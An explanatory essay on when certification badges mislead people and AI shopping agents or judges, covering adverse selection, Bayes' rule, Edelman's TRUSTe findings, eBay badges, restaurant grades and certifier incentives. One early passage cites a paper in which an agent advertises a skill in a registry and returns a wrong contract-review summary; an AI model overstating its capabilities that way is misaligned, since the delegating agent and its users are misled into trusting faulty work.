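# When certification badges mislead people and AI evaluators

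## What a badge claims and when it carries information

A certification badge is a mark, seal, label or certificate that a seller, website, firm or software developer displays to show that it has passed some check. Examples include organic labels on food, safety marks on toys and security seals on checkout pages. Badges are useful because buyers often cannot judge quality, or can do so only after they have paid. How informative a badge is depends on the check behind it and on which sellers sought one, which is harder to see.

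Suppose someone needs a refurbished laptop and finds two unfamiliar online shops selling the same model at the same price. Only one checkout page has a round green seal with the words "Verified Secure Shop". The shops look alike in every other respect, so the buyer bases the choice on the seal.

The buyer may also be an AI agent or an AI judge. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a user's goal with tools, such as a web browser and a memory, and with much less human oversight than step-by-step use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists online purchases as one of the tasks agents perform. An AI judge is a language model used to score, label, rank or choose between texts, products, people or other models. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines this practice formally.

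Agents still do very little of the world's shopping. Wahba (2026) reported in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it with transactions. When Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each, 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Landymore (2026) reported in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* that the payment processor Stripe recorded about $20 million in agents' orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday of 2026, compared with $40 billion in total payments over the same days a year earlier.

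### Hidden quality

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) is the classic account of the laptop buyer's problem, with used cars as the example. An owner knows whether a car is good, but a buyer knows only the average quality of the cars on sale and will pay only for that average. Owners of the best cars won't sell at that price, so the average quality falls, and the price falls with it. In Akerlof's numerical example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. At a price p, only owners of cars with quality p or less will sell. The average quality on offer is then at most p/2, which buyers value at no more than three quarters of p, so no trade takes place at any price, even though buyers value the cars more than their owners do. Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names and licences among the institutions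 that develop in response, and added that schools must be credible as certifiers of workers.

The same problem arises when software buys from software. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) describes a planning agent that searches a public registry and gives part of a contract review to another agent because that agent advertises the skill. The planner gets back a neat summary that is wrong. The paper traces the failure to Akerlof's mechanism, since the planner could not observe the other agent's reliability.

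Truthful labels help, even when they are incomplete. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) let participants delegate decisions to AI systems, some of them poor. Participants who saw each system's accuracy but not the quality of its data avoided poor systems at high rates, and the gain was large enough to offset a doubling in the share of poor systems. However, every system in the experiment had a label and every label was true, while real badges often meet neither condition.

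### The parties and the kinds of badge

A typical badge involves four parties. The laptop shop is the applicant. The certifier awards the badge, and the applicant commonly pays the certifier. An accreditation body may check the certifier. The relying party is the buyer or the buyer's agent, who reads the badge and acts on it but usually has no contract with the certifier. Edelman (2009) points out in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* that TRUSTe, once the best-known issuer of privacy seals for websites, forbade users in its terms from relying on its certifications.

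The official vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. A provider carries out a first-party check on itself, and the check remains first-party if the provider hires a consultant but controls the work. A purchaser or user carries out a second-party check. Someone independent of the provider, with no user interest in the product, carries out a third-party check. ISO/IEC reserve "certification" for third-party statements and call a provider's own statement a "declaration". Everyday badges do not follow this distinction, and badges that look similar can mean very different things.

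The CE mark on goods sold in Europe is often a self-declaration. The manufacturer assesses the product alone unless the law requires an outside check, in which case the four-digit number of an authorised body must appear beside the letters, as the European Union's *CE marking* page explains. A shopper who does not know about the number cannot tell whether an outside body was involved. The Netherlands Court of Audit, in *Unravel the system behind CE marking* (2017), warned that the mark is not a quality label and that authorities have to withdraw an average of 800 products covered by the system each year.

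A seal may show only that a business paid for it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Tested Green, a scheme that sold environmental certifications for $189.95 or $549.95. According to the FTC, a business only had to pay the fee to be certified. Two associations endorsed the scheme, and the respondent in the case owned both.

An audit gathers information about a system or process and evaluates how far it meets stated requirements. Readers can check the auditor's report, which may list exceptions and failures that the firm leaves out when it puts only the word "audited" on its website. With an accredited certificate, an accreditation body has also examined the certifier's competence, impartiality and consistency. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, notes that accreditation is not compulsory and that a certifier without it may still be reputable.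 ISO itself writes standards but does not certify anyone, so the claim "certified by ISO" is always false.

Two other kinds of badge fit the standard vocabulary less well. Online marketplaces give their own awards to listings, such as the promotional badges that *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) randomises in a mock shop for AI agents. A marketplace that earns money from the sale is not a disinterested third party. Automated scanners rate sites whether or not they apply. SiteAdvisor, the service whose data Edelman used, charged sites no fee. It entered a new email address in every web form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also installed downloadable programs on virtual computers and looked for spyware.

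### Four questions behind one mark

It is better to ask separately whether a badge is authentic, what it covers, whether the certifier checked well, and who chose to apply for it. Those who rely on badges tend to treat all of this as a single fact.

Authenticity is the easiest to check. The relying party needs to know that the named certifier issued the badge and has not since suspended or withdrawn it. People can look up accredited certificates one at a time in CertSearch, a global database, and software can query it automatically. ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification* notes that CertSearch holds only accredited certificates, so a missing entry does not prove a forgery. A successful lookup does not prove much either. Tested Green gave its customers a "certification verification page", and a buyer who checked it would have confirmed that a worthless badge was genuine.

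A badge's scope is the exact claim, system, version and period it covers, and readers tend to assume it is broader than it is. TRUSTe's rules did not limit email volume, so a site could send its registrants hundreds of messages a week and keep its privacy seal. Yet according to Edelman, users seemed to treat such seals as general signs of good business practice. Certifiers can encourage this mistake. FTC staff were concerned that some environmental seals could deceive people by suggesting broader benefits than the products had, and wrote to five providers of the seals and 28 businesses that used them. A seal that lists its grounds, for example "biodegradable, recyclable, compostable", avoids the problem if the list is accurate.

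Certifiers also differ in how thoroughly they check applicants. TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves. BBBOnLine, a rival run by the Better Business Bureau, required applicants to belong to a local bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, which made it slower and far smaller. Whoever relies on a badge rarely sees these differences, and accreditation is the main attempt to make them visible.

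What a badge tells people also depends on who applied for it, which relying parties seldom consider. Most badges are voluntary, so a shop with loyal customers may not bother to get one, while a shop with a poor record may want one badly. Economists call it adverse selection when worse candidates seek or obtain the badge more often than better ones. The term comes from insurance, where, as Akerlof describes, rising premiums leave customers who are increasingly sure they will need to claim. It can happen with seals too. Edelman found that sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it.

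### The condition for good news

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows exactly when a badge should raise a relying party's confidence. Let P(good) be the share of sellers who are good and P(badge | good) the share of good sellers who hold the badge. Then:

P(good | badge) = P(badge | good) × P(good) / P(badge)

P(bad | badge) = P(badge | bad) × P(bad) / P(badge)

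Dividing the first line by the second removes P(badge) and leaves a relation between odds:

P(good | badge) / P(bad | badge) = [P(good) / P(bad)] × [P(badge | good) / P(badge | bad)]

The posterior odds that a seller with a badge is good equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how often good sellers hold the badge divided by how often bad sellers do. The badge is good news if the ratio is above 1, carries no information if it is 1, and is bad news if it is below 1. Edelman derives the same condition in terms of probabilities, showing that a certification raises a rational consumer's confidence only if trustworthy sites hold it more often than untrustworthy ones. Edelman also proves that this can be tested by checking whether certified sites are more trustworthy than uncertified ones. The two tests agree because the overall share of good sites is a weighted average of the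 shares among certified and uncertified sites, so if one share is above the average, the other is below it.

A hypothetical market of 1,000 laptop shops, 800 good and 200 bad, illustrates the size of the effect. A shop picked at random has an 80% chance of being good, so the prior odds are 4 to 1.

| Likelihood ratio | Good shops with the seal | Bad shops with the seal | Chance that a shop with the seal is good | Chance that a shop without it is good |
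|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 400 of 800 (50%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 95% | 69% |
| 1 | 240 of 800 (30%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 80% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 160 of 800 (20%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 67% | 84% |

With a ratio of 0.5, the buyer should choose the shop without the seal. Yet two thirds of the shops that display it are still good, so most people who trust the seal will be satisfied and have no reason to suspect that it misled them. The opposite mistake is to treat a good ratio as a guarantee. If only one shop in ten were good, a seal with a ratio of 5 would raise the odds that a shop is good from 1:9 to 5:9, and the shop would still probably be bad.

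Even a real check may not make a badge evidence that a shop is good, because the ratio also depends on which shops apply. To hold a badge honestly, a shop must apply and then pass, so the holding rate is the application rate times the pass rate. Suppose that 25% of good shops apply and the certifier passes 80% of them, while 80% of bad shops apply and the certifier passes half. The certifier fails bad applicants more than twice as often as good ones, but 20% of good shops and 40% of bad shops still end up with the seal (the bottom row of the table). Forgery makes this worse if bad shops forge more. Each ratio also applies only to a particular claim, so a seal might have a ratio of 5 for encrypted payments and 1 for whether the laptop arrives.

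### Costly signals

Bad sellers may not apply for a badge that is worth money to them if earning it costs them more than it costs good sellers. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) makes the parallel argument about education. In its example, an employer cannot tell workers who are worth 1 from workers who are worth 2. Reaching a level of education y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches some level y* and 1 to everyone else. The less productive stay out if 2 − y* is less than 1, and the more productive go ahead if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1, so any y* between 1 and 2 separates the groups perfectly. Education adds nothing to productivity in this example and is informative only because it costs the better workers less. If y* is below 1, both groups get the education and the employer cannot use it to tell them apart.

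A flat fee therefore does little to make a badge informative, because honest and dishonest shops pay the same $189.95. A dishonest shop may even gain more from the badge because it has less reputation of its own, and then the ratio can drop below 1. An inspection can make a badge informative if a well-run shop passes it easily and a badly run one would first have to change how it does business.

A signal that used to work can also become less informative when it takes less effort to produce. On the job platform Freelancer.com, workers once had to spend time to tailor a proposal to a job. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found that before language models spread, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances as much as lowering the bid by $26. Employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply afterwards. Among proposals written with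 the platform's own AI tool, more tailored ones tended to involve less effort. In their simulation of a market without this signal, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52% after an AI cover-letter tool was introduced, with a larger fall among experienced employers. Employers turned to work histories instead.

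Those employers hired repeatedly and could learn from the results, as Spence's model assumes. Someone who buys one laptop from one shop gets almost no such feedback. Edelman argues that a worthless seal can stay profitable for this kind of reason, as long as enough users keep trusting it for sites to recover what they pay for it.

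## Evidence that some seals attract worse participants

Edelman tested whether worse websites end up with privacy seals. The work appeared as a draft in 2006 and a conference paper in 2009, and *Adverse Selection in Online 'Trust' Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011) repeated the main result in a journal. The study covers about half a million of the most visited websites, as ranked by a large US internet provider. Edelman identified certified sites from the member lists published by TRUSTe and BBBOnLine.

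The papers use SiteAdvisor's ratings to measure trustworthiness. SiteAdvisor's robots counted junk mail, tested downloads for spyware, and looked for excessive pop-ups, scams, security exploits and links to other bad sites. Edelman sat on the advisory board of SiteAdvisor, a for-profit firm, as the papers disclose. This gave Edelman a reason to think well of the ratings, but the tests were automated and did not depend on Edelman's judgement of individual sites.

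| Seal | Holders rated trustworthy | Holders rated untrustworthy | Untrustworthy share of holders | Untrustworthy share of other sites | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 874 | 50 | 5.4% | 2.5% | 0.45 |
| BBBOnLine | 284 | 3 | 1.0% | 2.5% | 2.4 |

Of the 924 sites TRUSTe certified, 50 were untrustworthy. If they had been untrustworthy at the same rate as the 528,457 sites without its seal, the number would have been 23. The seal appeared on 0.17% of trustworthy sites and 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, a likelihood ratio of 0.45. Seeing the seal should therefore have lowered a user's odds that a site was trustworthy from about 39 to 1 to about 17 to 1.

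SiteAdvisor still found nothing seriously wrong with 94.6% of the certified sites. A missing seal was almost no evidence about whether a site was trustworthy, because so few sites, trustworthy or not, had one.

BBBOnLine's ratio of 2.4 is much less certain because it rests on only three bad sites among 287 members. At the rate for uncertified sites, about seven members would have been bad, so four more bad sites would have eliminated the advantage.

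### Controls and complex sites

Popular or commercial sites might be both safer and more likely to seek a seal, so Edelman also ran probit regressions, which estimate how each characteristic of a site shifts its probability of being trustworthy. The coefficient on TRUSTe certification is negative, meaning that certified sites are less likely to be trustworthy. It is −0.356 with no controls, −0.302 after controlling for traffic, and −0.276 after also controlling for whether the address ends in .com or .org. All three are significant at the 0.1% level. The coefficients for BBBOnLine range from 0.349 to 0.416 with a standard error of 0.217, and none is significant at the 5% level.

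A more serious worry is that TRUSTe's members tend to run complex sites. A site with sign-up forms and downloads can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways than a page of text can. Edelman therefore repeated the analysis using only sites with such features. TRUSTe's coefficient shrank to −0.187 and was significant only at the 5% level. For a site with the control variables set to zero, the estimates imply a failure rate of about 6.9% with the seal and 4.7% without it. Sites with the seal were still about one and a half times as likely to fail, compared with more than twice as likely in the headline result. The restricted comparison is more relevant to someone deciding whether to enter an email address into a form.

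The 2009 version seems inconsistent about BBBOnLine on complex sites. Its text says that BBBOnLine's advantage holds in this test, but its table, like the one in the 2006 draft, gives a coefficient of −0.439 (standard error 0.236), which would mean that BBBOnLine's members did worse than other complex sites.

The minus sign is probably a misprint. A coefficient of −0.439 implies that about 11% of BBBOnLine's complex sites failed. Only three BBBOnLine members failed in the whole sample, so there could be at most about 27 such sites, which would give a standard error above 0.3. With a plus sign, the implied failure rate is just under 2%, so three failures would correspond to about 170 sites, and the standard error would be close to the printed one. The estimate is not statistically significant with either sign. The 2009 abstract describes BBBOnLine as having positive but limited value, while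 the abstract of the 2011 version does not mention it.

### A seal that got worse

Edelman also used lists saved by the Internet Archive to trace TRUSTe's membership back to 1998. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 or the 61 certified that July was untrustworthy. The share of untrustworthy members was 1.77% in January 2000, 2.61% in January 2002 and 3.41% in January 2006. The share nearly doubled between 2000 and 2006, while membership grew only from 1,467 to 1,554.

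The zeros at the start of the series are weak evidence of early quality. At a failure rate of 2.5%, a group of 61 sites would contain only one or two bad ones on average. The series also applies SiteAdvisor's ratings from around 2006 to the old member lists. A site that behaved badly in 1999 but had reformed by 2006 counts as trustworthy throughout, so the early figures may be too low.

The final figure of 3.41% differs from the 5.4% in the table because the historical series covers all 1,554 listed members, while the table covers only the 924 popular enough to enter the main sample. Of the 1,554 members, 3.41% is 53 bad sites. If both figures use the same ratings, 50 of those 53 were among the popular members and only about three were among the other 630. Edelman gives no failure rate for unpopular sites without a seal, so the finding that sites with the seal are worse holds only for popular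 sites.

### TRUSTe's reply

TRUSTe (2006) replied on 25 September, the day Edelman announced the study. It argued that SiteAdvisor was a useful monitoring tool but not an authority on privacy, and that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred towards rating sites as untrustworthy. TRUSTe checked whether a site disclosed what it did with personal data, gave users a choice and followed its stated policy.

This objection is fair if the study is read as showing that certified sites violated their privacy policies more often than other sites did. The counts cannot show that, because a site could fail SiteAdvisor's tests without breaking TRUSTe's rules, which placed no restriction on software downloads, for example. Edelman answers that SiteAdvisor measured the conduct users cared about.

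Two earlier studies that Edelman summarises looked more directly at privacy, which is what TRUSTe certifies. LaRose and Rifon (2002), in *Your Privacy Is Assured – Of Being Invaded*, scored 200 sites by hand and found that the privacy policies of certified sites allowed more invasive data collection than those of uncertified sites. Jamal, Maier and Sunder (2003), in *Privacy in E-Commerce*, found that certifications tended to deliver what they promised, but looked at only 34 well-known sites. The findings are compatible, because a site can keep every promise in a privacy policy that lets it collect a great deal of data.

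TRUSTe also defended its process, writing that on average 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first. However, a refusal rate doesn't show whether TRUSTe refused the right applicants. If the 924 certified sites were the 88% that succeeded, TRUSTe turned away about 126 others. If all 126 were untrustworthy, its check would have been quite effective, but about 17% of its applicants would have been untrustworthy, a far more severe case of adverse selection than the one Edelman measured. If the refusals were random, the check would not have improved the group at all. In both cases, 5.4% of the certified sites would be untrustworthy.

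Edelman compared sites with and without the seal but did not measure how certification changed a site. The changes TRUSTe required may have made many applicants better than they were before, and its members could still have been worse than other sites because they started from a lower point. Edelman notes that TRUSTe did not report what the changes were, even in general terms, so outsiders could not tell how much they helped.

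TRUSTe's third argument concerned four sites that Edelman had named. Direct Revenue, which made advertising software known to install itself without consent, had left the programme. MaxMoolah, a "free gift" site that sent 485 emails a week to a test address, had also left. WebHancer, a maker of tracking software, was still certified and would have to submit its software to a new programme. FunWebProducts, which distributed a browser toolbar, had never held the seal and was on the member list because of a database error.

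Edelman responds in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that TRUSTe had certified MaxMoolah for more than 13 months and Direct Revenue for at least eight, and that their practices were bad all along. Carolyn Hodge, commenting for TRUSTe beneath its reply, wrote that some companies had left the programme because Edelman pointed them out, which supports Edelman's complaint that outsiders were finding the violations. TRUSTe said that consumer complaints had led to severe sanctions. But by Edelman's count of TRUSTe's own published reports, none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 led it to revoke a member's seal, order an on-site audit or require a member to change its practices. The FTC later took action against TRUSTe over its rechecks of members.

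The listing error is a bigger problem for both TRUSTe and Edelman. Edelman found six other nearly identical sites from the same company on TRUSTe's list, some of which had been there for 17 months or longer. Anyone who checked whether those sites were certified would have received a false answer. But Edelman's data came from the same list. If all seven sites were in the main sample, were rated untrustworthy and had never held the seal, correcting the error would lower TRUSTe's count of untrustworthy sites from 50 to 43 and raise the likelihood ratio from 0.45 to 0.52. About 28 of the 50 would have to be mistakes before the ratio reached 1.

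### How a bad seal survives

If users learned that a seal was worthless, they would ignore it, sites would stop paying for it and it would disappear. Edelman's 2006 draft offers two models of why this may take a long time or never happen.

In the first model, users learn slowly. The quality of sites is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the certifier observes it perfectly and earns a fixed profit on every seal it issues. It begins with a strict minimum quality, Q₁, and then lowers the minimum to Q₂. Users do not notice at once. In each period their belief about the minimum is a weighted average of their previous belief, with weight ρ, and the truth, with weight 1 − ρ. By period t they believe that the minimum is:

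ρᵗ⁻¹ × Q₁ + (1 − ρᵗ⁻¹) × Q₂

Users keep trusting the seal until their belief about its quality falls below the level they require. Suppose the certifier lowers its standard from 0.8 to 0.2, and users require 0.5. If they put a weight of 0.9 on their previous belief, they trust the seal through period 7. If the weight is only 0.5, they trust it only through period 2. While users still trust the seal, the certifier can sell it to 80% of sites instead of 20%. Lowering the standard is most profitable when users forget slowly and the certifier cares little about the distant future.

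People are likely to learn slowly here because junk mail may arrive weeks after they fill in a form, and few can trace it to a particular site, let alone to the seal on that site. TRUSTe's history also fits the model. Reputable companies founded it, hoping that private certification would spare them FTC regulation, and sites with more dubious practices joined later. The share of bad members rose, as the model predicts.

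But slow learning alone does not make certified sites worse than uncertified ones. Even when the cutoff in the first model is low, every certified site is above it and every uncertified site is below it. The likelihood ratio can fall below 1 only if some good sites choose not to seek certification.

The second model explains why they would. Some users are naive and always trust the seal, and new ones keep arriving. A site buys the seal if

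n × π × p × r > c

where n is its number of visitors a year, π its profit per sale, p the share of visitors who are naive, r the increase in a naive visitor's chance of buying when the seal is present, and c the yearly cost of the seal. Consider an unknown shop with 100,000 visitors, a profit of $10 per sale and a naive share of 20%. If the seal raises those visitors' chance of buying by two percentage points, it brings in $4,000 a year, and the shop will gladly pay $3,000 for it. A familiar shop with the same traffic may gain only half a percentage point, or $1,000, because its visitors trust it already. It does without. The quality of the shop appears nowhere in the formula except through the cost of complying, and lax rules keep that cost low for bad shops.

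Edelman did not solve for an equilibrium in this model, and users in it never change their minds. The model also doesn't explain why Microsoft and eBay displayed TRUSTe's seal, since neither needed it to win trust. According to Edelman, large companies kept supporting TRUSTe because it served their regulatory goals. Their presence probably helped the weaker members, since people who had seen the seal on Microsoft's site had reason to trust it on other sites.

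### Badges computed from a seller's record

Adverse selection is less of a risk when the certifier bases the badge on records it already holds. eBay did this with its badge for top-rated sellers, which replaced the less strict "Powerseller" badge in September 2009. *Raising the Bar* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2019) studies the effects of that change.

A Powerseller needed a minimum sales volume, at least 98% positive feedback and an average of at least 4.6 out of 5 on detailed ratings. The new badge also required that low ratings and buyer disputes each affect no more than about 0.5% of a seller's transactions. Only eBay could see the dispute data, so buyers got information from the badge that they could not have looked up. The share of sellers with a badge fell from about 10% to about 4%.

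Ordinary feedback scores were a poor measure of quality because the median seller had 100% positive feedback. Hui and colleagues instead divided the number of positive ratings by the number of all transactions, so transactions without a rating lowered a seller's score. Sellers who kept a badge under the new rules scored higher than those who lost it, the opposite of the pattern at TRUSTe. Part of this difference arises because buyer feedback is used both to award the badge and to calculate the score.

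The stricter badge requirements affected some of eBay's roughly 400 product categories much more than others, with the simulated loss of badges ranging from under 10% to as much as 50%. In the harder-hit categories, the average quality of new sellers rose more, and the difference lasted for the full year studied. The only existing sellers who clearly improved were those who lost the badge and regained it within three months. The stricter badge mostly changed who entered the market, though it also made a limited number of sellers near the threshold try harder.

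Under the old rules, a seller without a badge was probably poor, but after eBay raised its requirements, many decent sellers lacked one too. The prices of unbadged sellers rose relative to those of sellers who had just lost their badges. Higher prices for unbadged sellers should attract bad entrants as well as good ones. In the AEA's *Market design and third-party certificates* (2023), a summary of the published paper, Hui says that this happened. The 2019 version supports this only weakly, because the rise in quality among the best fifth of entrants was statistically significant but the fall among the worst was not. eBay also moved top-rated sellers up its search results at the same time, which may have caused the price changes.

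eBay changed the criteria again in 2016. Hui, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Designing Quality Certificates*, describe how it removed most consumer reports from them and added direct measures of what sellers do. These included shipping on time, according to Sifat and Alam (2026), in *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do*, who summarise the published study. Sellers improved on the things that eBay measured, particularly if they were near the cutoff, and many settled just above it. The badge influenced buyers more in categories where eBay's measures tracked buyers' own satisfaction. Fewer than 1% of buyers opened the detailed ratings on sellers' profile pages, so for nearly everyone the badge was the only summary of a seller's record that they saw.

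### Restaurant grades that nobody applies for

Restaurants do not apply for hygiene grades, so dirty ones cannot opt out of being graded. In January 1998 Los Angeles County began issuing a grade card after each health inspection, and most cities in the county soon required restaurants to put it in the window.

Jin and Leslie (2003) reported in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* that restaurant hygiene grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5% and reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. They also found that customers began to respond to hygiene. Before the cards, revenue had not varied with hygiene scores, but afterward a restaurant with an A earned about 5% more than it would have with a B.

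The finding on illness became famous but did not hold up. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital data from five years to 26. The longer record showed that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state and peaked around 1994. Admissions in Los Angeles were already falling from that peak when grading began. Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with all of California, including the north, which the outbreak had not affected. When Ho and colleagues applied the same method to southern counties that had not introduced grades, they found the same apparent effect.

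In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions had fallen relative to central and northern California, but accepted that the fall was insignificant relative to the rest of southern California. They suggested that the benefits of grading might have spilled over into neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, found this implausible because the decline was about as large and as fast across ten counties as in Los Angeles, and had begun four years before the first card. They attributed the decline to reforms in egg production after investigators traced much of the outbreak to a single large ranch, an explanation that fits the timing much better.

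Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the other two findings and do not dispute them, but the finding on inspection scores has lost some support. Jin and Leslie recognised that scores might have risen because inspectors became more lenient once a bad grade could cost a restaurant money. They used the fall in illness to argue that kitchens had really become cleaner. Without that fall, leniency is harder to rule out. The finding on revenue shows that customers used the grades, whether or not the grades were accurate.

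Evidence from elsewhere is more encouraging about accuracy. barfblog's *Make it mandatory* describes a study in England, Wales and Northern Ireland that found an association between hygiene scores and contamination in food samples from the same premises. This comparison matters for a likelihood ratio because it checks the grade against an independent measure of what customers care about. In New York City, salmonella infections fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state after the city introduced letter grades, according to Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018). That figure comes from a before-and-after comparison between regions, the same kind of evidence that proved unreliable in Los Angeles.

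### How general the TRUSTe result is

The result does not automatically extend to other website seals. BBBOnLine's privacy seal showed no significant adverse selection, which Edelman attributes to closer examination of applicants. But this careful checking was hard to extend to large numbers of sites. The privacy seal had only 631 certificates issued, applicants faced a backlog, and the program later stopped accepting new applicants. The Better Business Bureau also ran a reliability seal with about fifty thousand members. It examined them less closely, and they were somewhat less trustworthy than members with the privacy seal.

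Search advertising showed the same pattern, even though it involved no seals. Edelman collected the results of 1,397 popular searches on five search engines and compared the paid advertisements with the ordinary listings. Among the top ten results on Google, SiteAdvisor rated 5.9% of the advertised sites as untrustworthy, compared with 2.7% of the ordinary ones. On Ask, the figures were 8.3% and 2.9%. A site could buy an advertisement, but it generally needed links from other sites to rank well in the ordinary listings, and those are harder for a bad site to get.

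Whether buyers can judge a product before buying it also matters. According to Edelman's summary of *Quality Uncertainty and Adverse Selection in Sponsored Search Markets*, by Animesh, Ramachandran and Viswanathan, lower-quality firms bid more for search advertisements when customers could judge the product only after buying it, or not at all. Higher-quality firms bid more when customers could inspect the product beforehand.

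Sites applied for TRUSTe's seal voluntarily, TRUSTe relied heavily on what they reported about themselves, and users seldom learned which site had harmed them. A badge that shares these features deserves suspicion, but TRUSTe's ratio of 0.45 describes only one seal on popular websites in January 2006. Finding out whether another badge attracts worse participants requires comparing holders with non-holders on an outcome that the certifier does not control.

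## How certifiers' incentives change what a badge means

The certifier's willingness to turn away bad applicants also affects how many of them get a badge. TRUSTe, like most certifiers, used the issuer-pays model, in which the certified party chooses and pays the certifier. Financial auditors, credit rating agencies and environmental auditors are usually paid the same way.

### What a refusal costs

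An applicant that expects to fail a strict check can look for a lenient certifier. The certifier it picks earns a fee, and often renewal fees for as long as the applicant remains a customer. Refusing the applicant ends that income immediately, while wrongly approving it doesn't hurt the certifier at first, because the harm falls on those who rely on the badge. The certifier's reputation suffers only once enough of them trace the harm to the badge, which tends to happen slowly if at all.

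According to Edelman, TRUSTe revoked only two of its customers' certifications in its first ten years. In 2004 it investigated complaints about Gratis Internet and cleared the company. Litigation by the New York Attorney General later revealed that Gratis had sold the names, addresses and phone numbers of 7.2 million users, contrary to its own privacy policy.

A small example shows what a certifier has to weigh. Suppose it charges $3,000 for a seal and has just examined an online shop that ought to fail. If it issues the seal anyway and the mistake becomes public, it will lose 100 other customers, or $300,000 in fees. Let F be the income from the applicant, L the loss after exposure, and q the chance that the mistake comes to light and people blame the certifier. A certifier that cares only about money issues the seal if

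F > q × L

The break-even value of q is therefore $3,000 / $300,000, or 1%. If fewer than one in a hundred such mistakes ever come back to the certifier, it gains by approving the shop. Small changes to the example make approval more tempting:

| Change to the example | Chance of exposure below which approval pays |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| Exposure takes three years, and the certifier discounts the future by 20% a year | 1.7% |
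| The shop would pay the fee for five years | 5% |
| The applicant is a large firm that pays $30,000 | 10% |

An outside check has the opposite effect. If someone independent re-examined one seal in five at random and published the mistakes, the expected loss from approving the shop would be $60,000, or 20 times the fee.

### Models of certifiers

*Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) analyses when reputation is enough to keep a certifier honest. A producer with a poor product can bribe the certifier, but buyers eventually discover the true quality and stop trusting a certifier that has deceived them. Honesty therefore pays only if the certifier's future profits from honest work exceed the bribe. This requires a high price for certification, which may even exceed what a monopolist would charge if bribery were impossible. A very cheap badge is therefore a reason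 for suspicion. A larger certifier also has more reason to stay honest, because one with twice as many customers has twice as much to lose from one discovered bribe. Strausz concludes that honest certification tends towards monopoly, with specialised certifiers that "sell reputation as a service to other firms".

A badge can be uninformative even if the certifier never lies. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, assumes that a monopoly certifier learns each seller's quality perfectly and follows the disclosure rule it announces. Its most profitable rule is to reveal only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth, and the certifier gives its badge to anyone who pays. If buyers assume that products without the badge have quality 0, they pay nothing for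 them. They pay the average, 0.5, for products with the badge, so the certifier can charge each seller almost 0.5. Every seller buys the badge, so it doesn't help buyers distinguish good products from bad ones, and its likelihood ratio is 1.

Publishing each seller's exact quality would earn the certifier much less. At a fee of f, sellers with quality below 2f would do better without certification, since buyers would pay f, the average quality of that group, for an uncertified product. The certifier would collect f from the remaining 1 − 2f of sellers, or at most 0.125 per seller averaged over all sellers. Edelman cites Lizzeri's result to explain TRUSTe's low standards.

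*Coarse Grades*, by Harbaugh and Rasmusen, argues that a certifier that wants to inform the public may also do best with broad grades, such as pass/fail. Producers of middling quality who would not pay to advertise a score of 60 out of 100 may apply for a simple pass, so the public learns something about more products. A pass/fail badge therefore does not prove that the certifier is maximising its profit.

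Applicants can also make badges misleading even when every certifier is honest. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, study issuers of securities who can obtain several ratings and disclose only the most favourable. Each rating is unbiased but contains some error, and investors do not allow for the ratings they never see, so the disclosed rating is too high on average. The bias is small for simple assets, because the agencies nearly agree, and larger for complex ones, because their ratings differ more. It also increases with the number of agencies.

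The same thing happens with pass/fail badges. Suppose each certifier passes 90% of good applicants and 10% of bad ones, so its badge has a likelihood ratio of 9. If applicants can try up to three certifiers whose mistakes are independent, 99.9% of good applicants and 27.1% of bad ones will get at least one badge. The ratio falls to 3.7, even though no certifier has lowered its standards.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) combines shopping for ratings with dishonest certifiers and trusting readers. A rating agency has imperfect private information about an investment and can knowingly overstate its quality. The issuer buys the rating only if it is favourable. Some investors take ratings at face value, while others allow for the agency's incentives. An agency that is caught loses future profits, so it weighs the fee against that expected loss, much as in the example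 above. It inflates ratings when many investors are trusting and failures are unlikely, as in an economic boom. Two competing agencies can serve the market worse than one, because the issuer can choose whichever offers the better rating.

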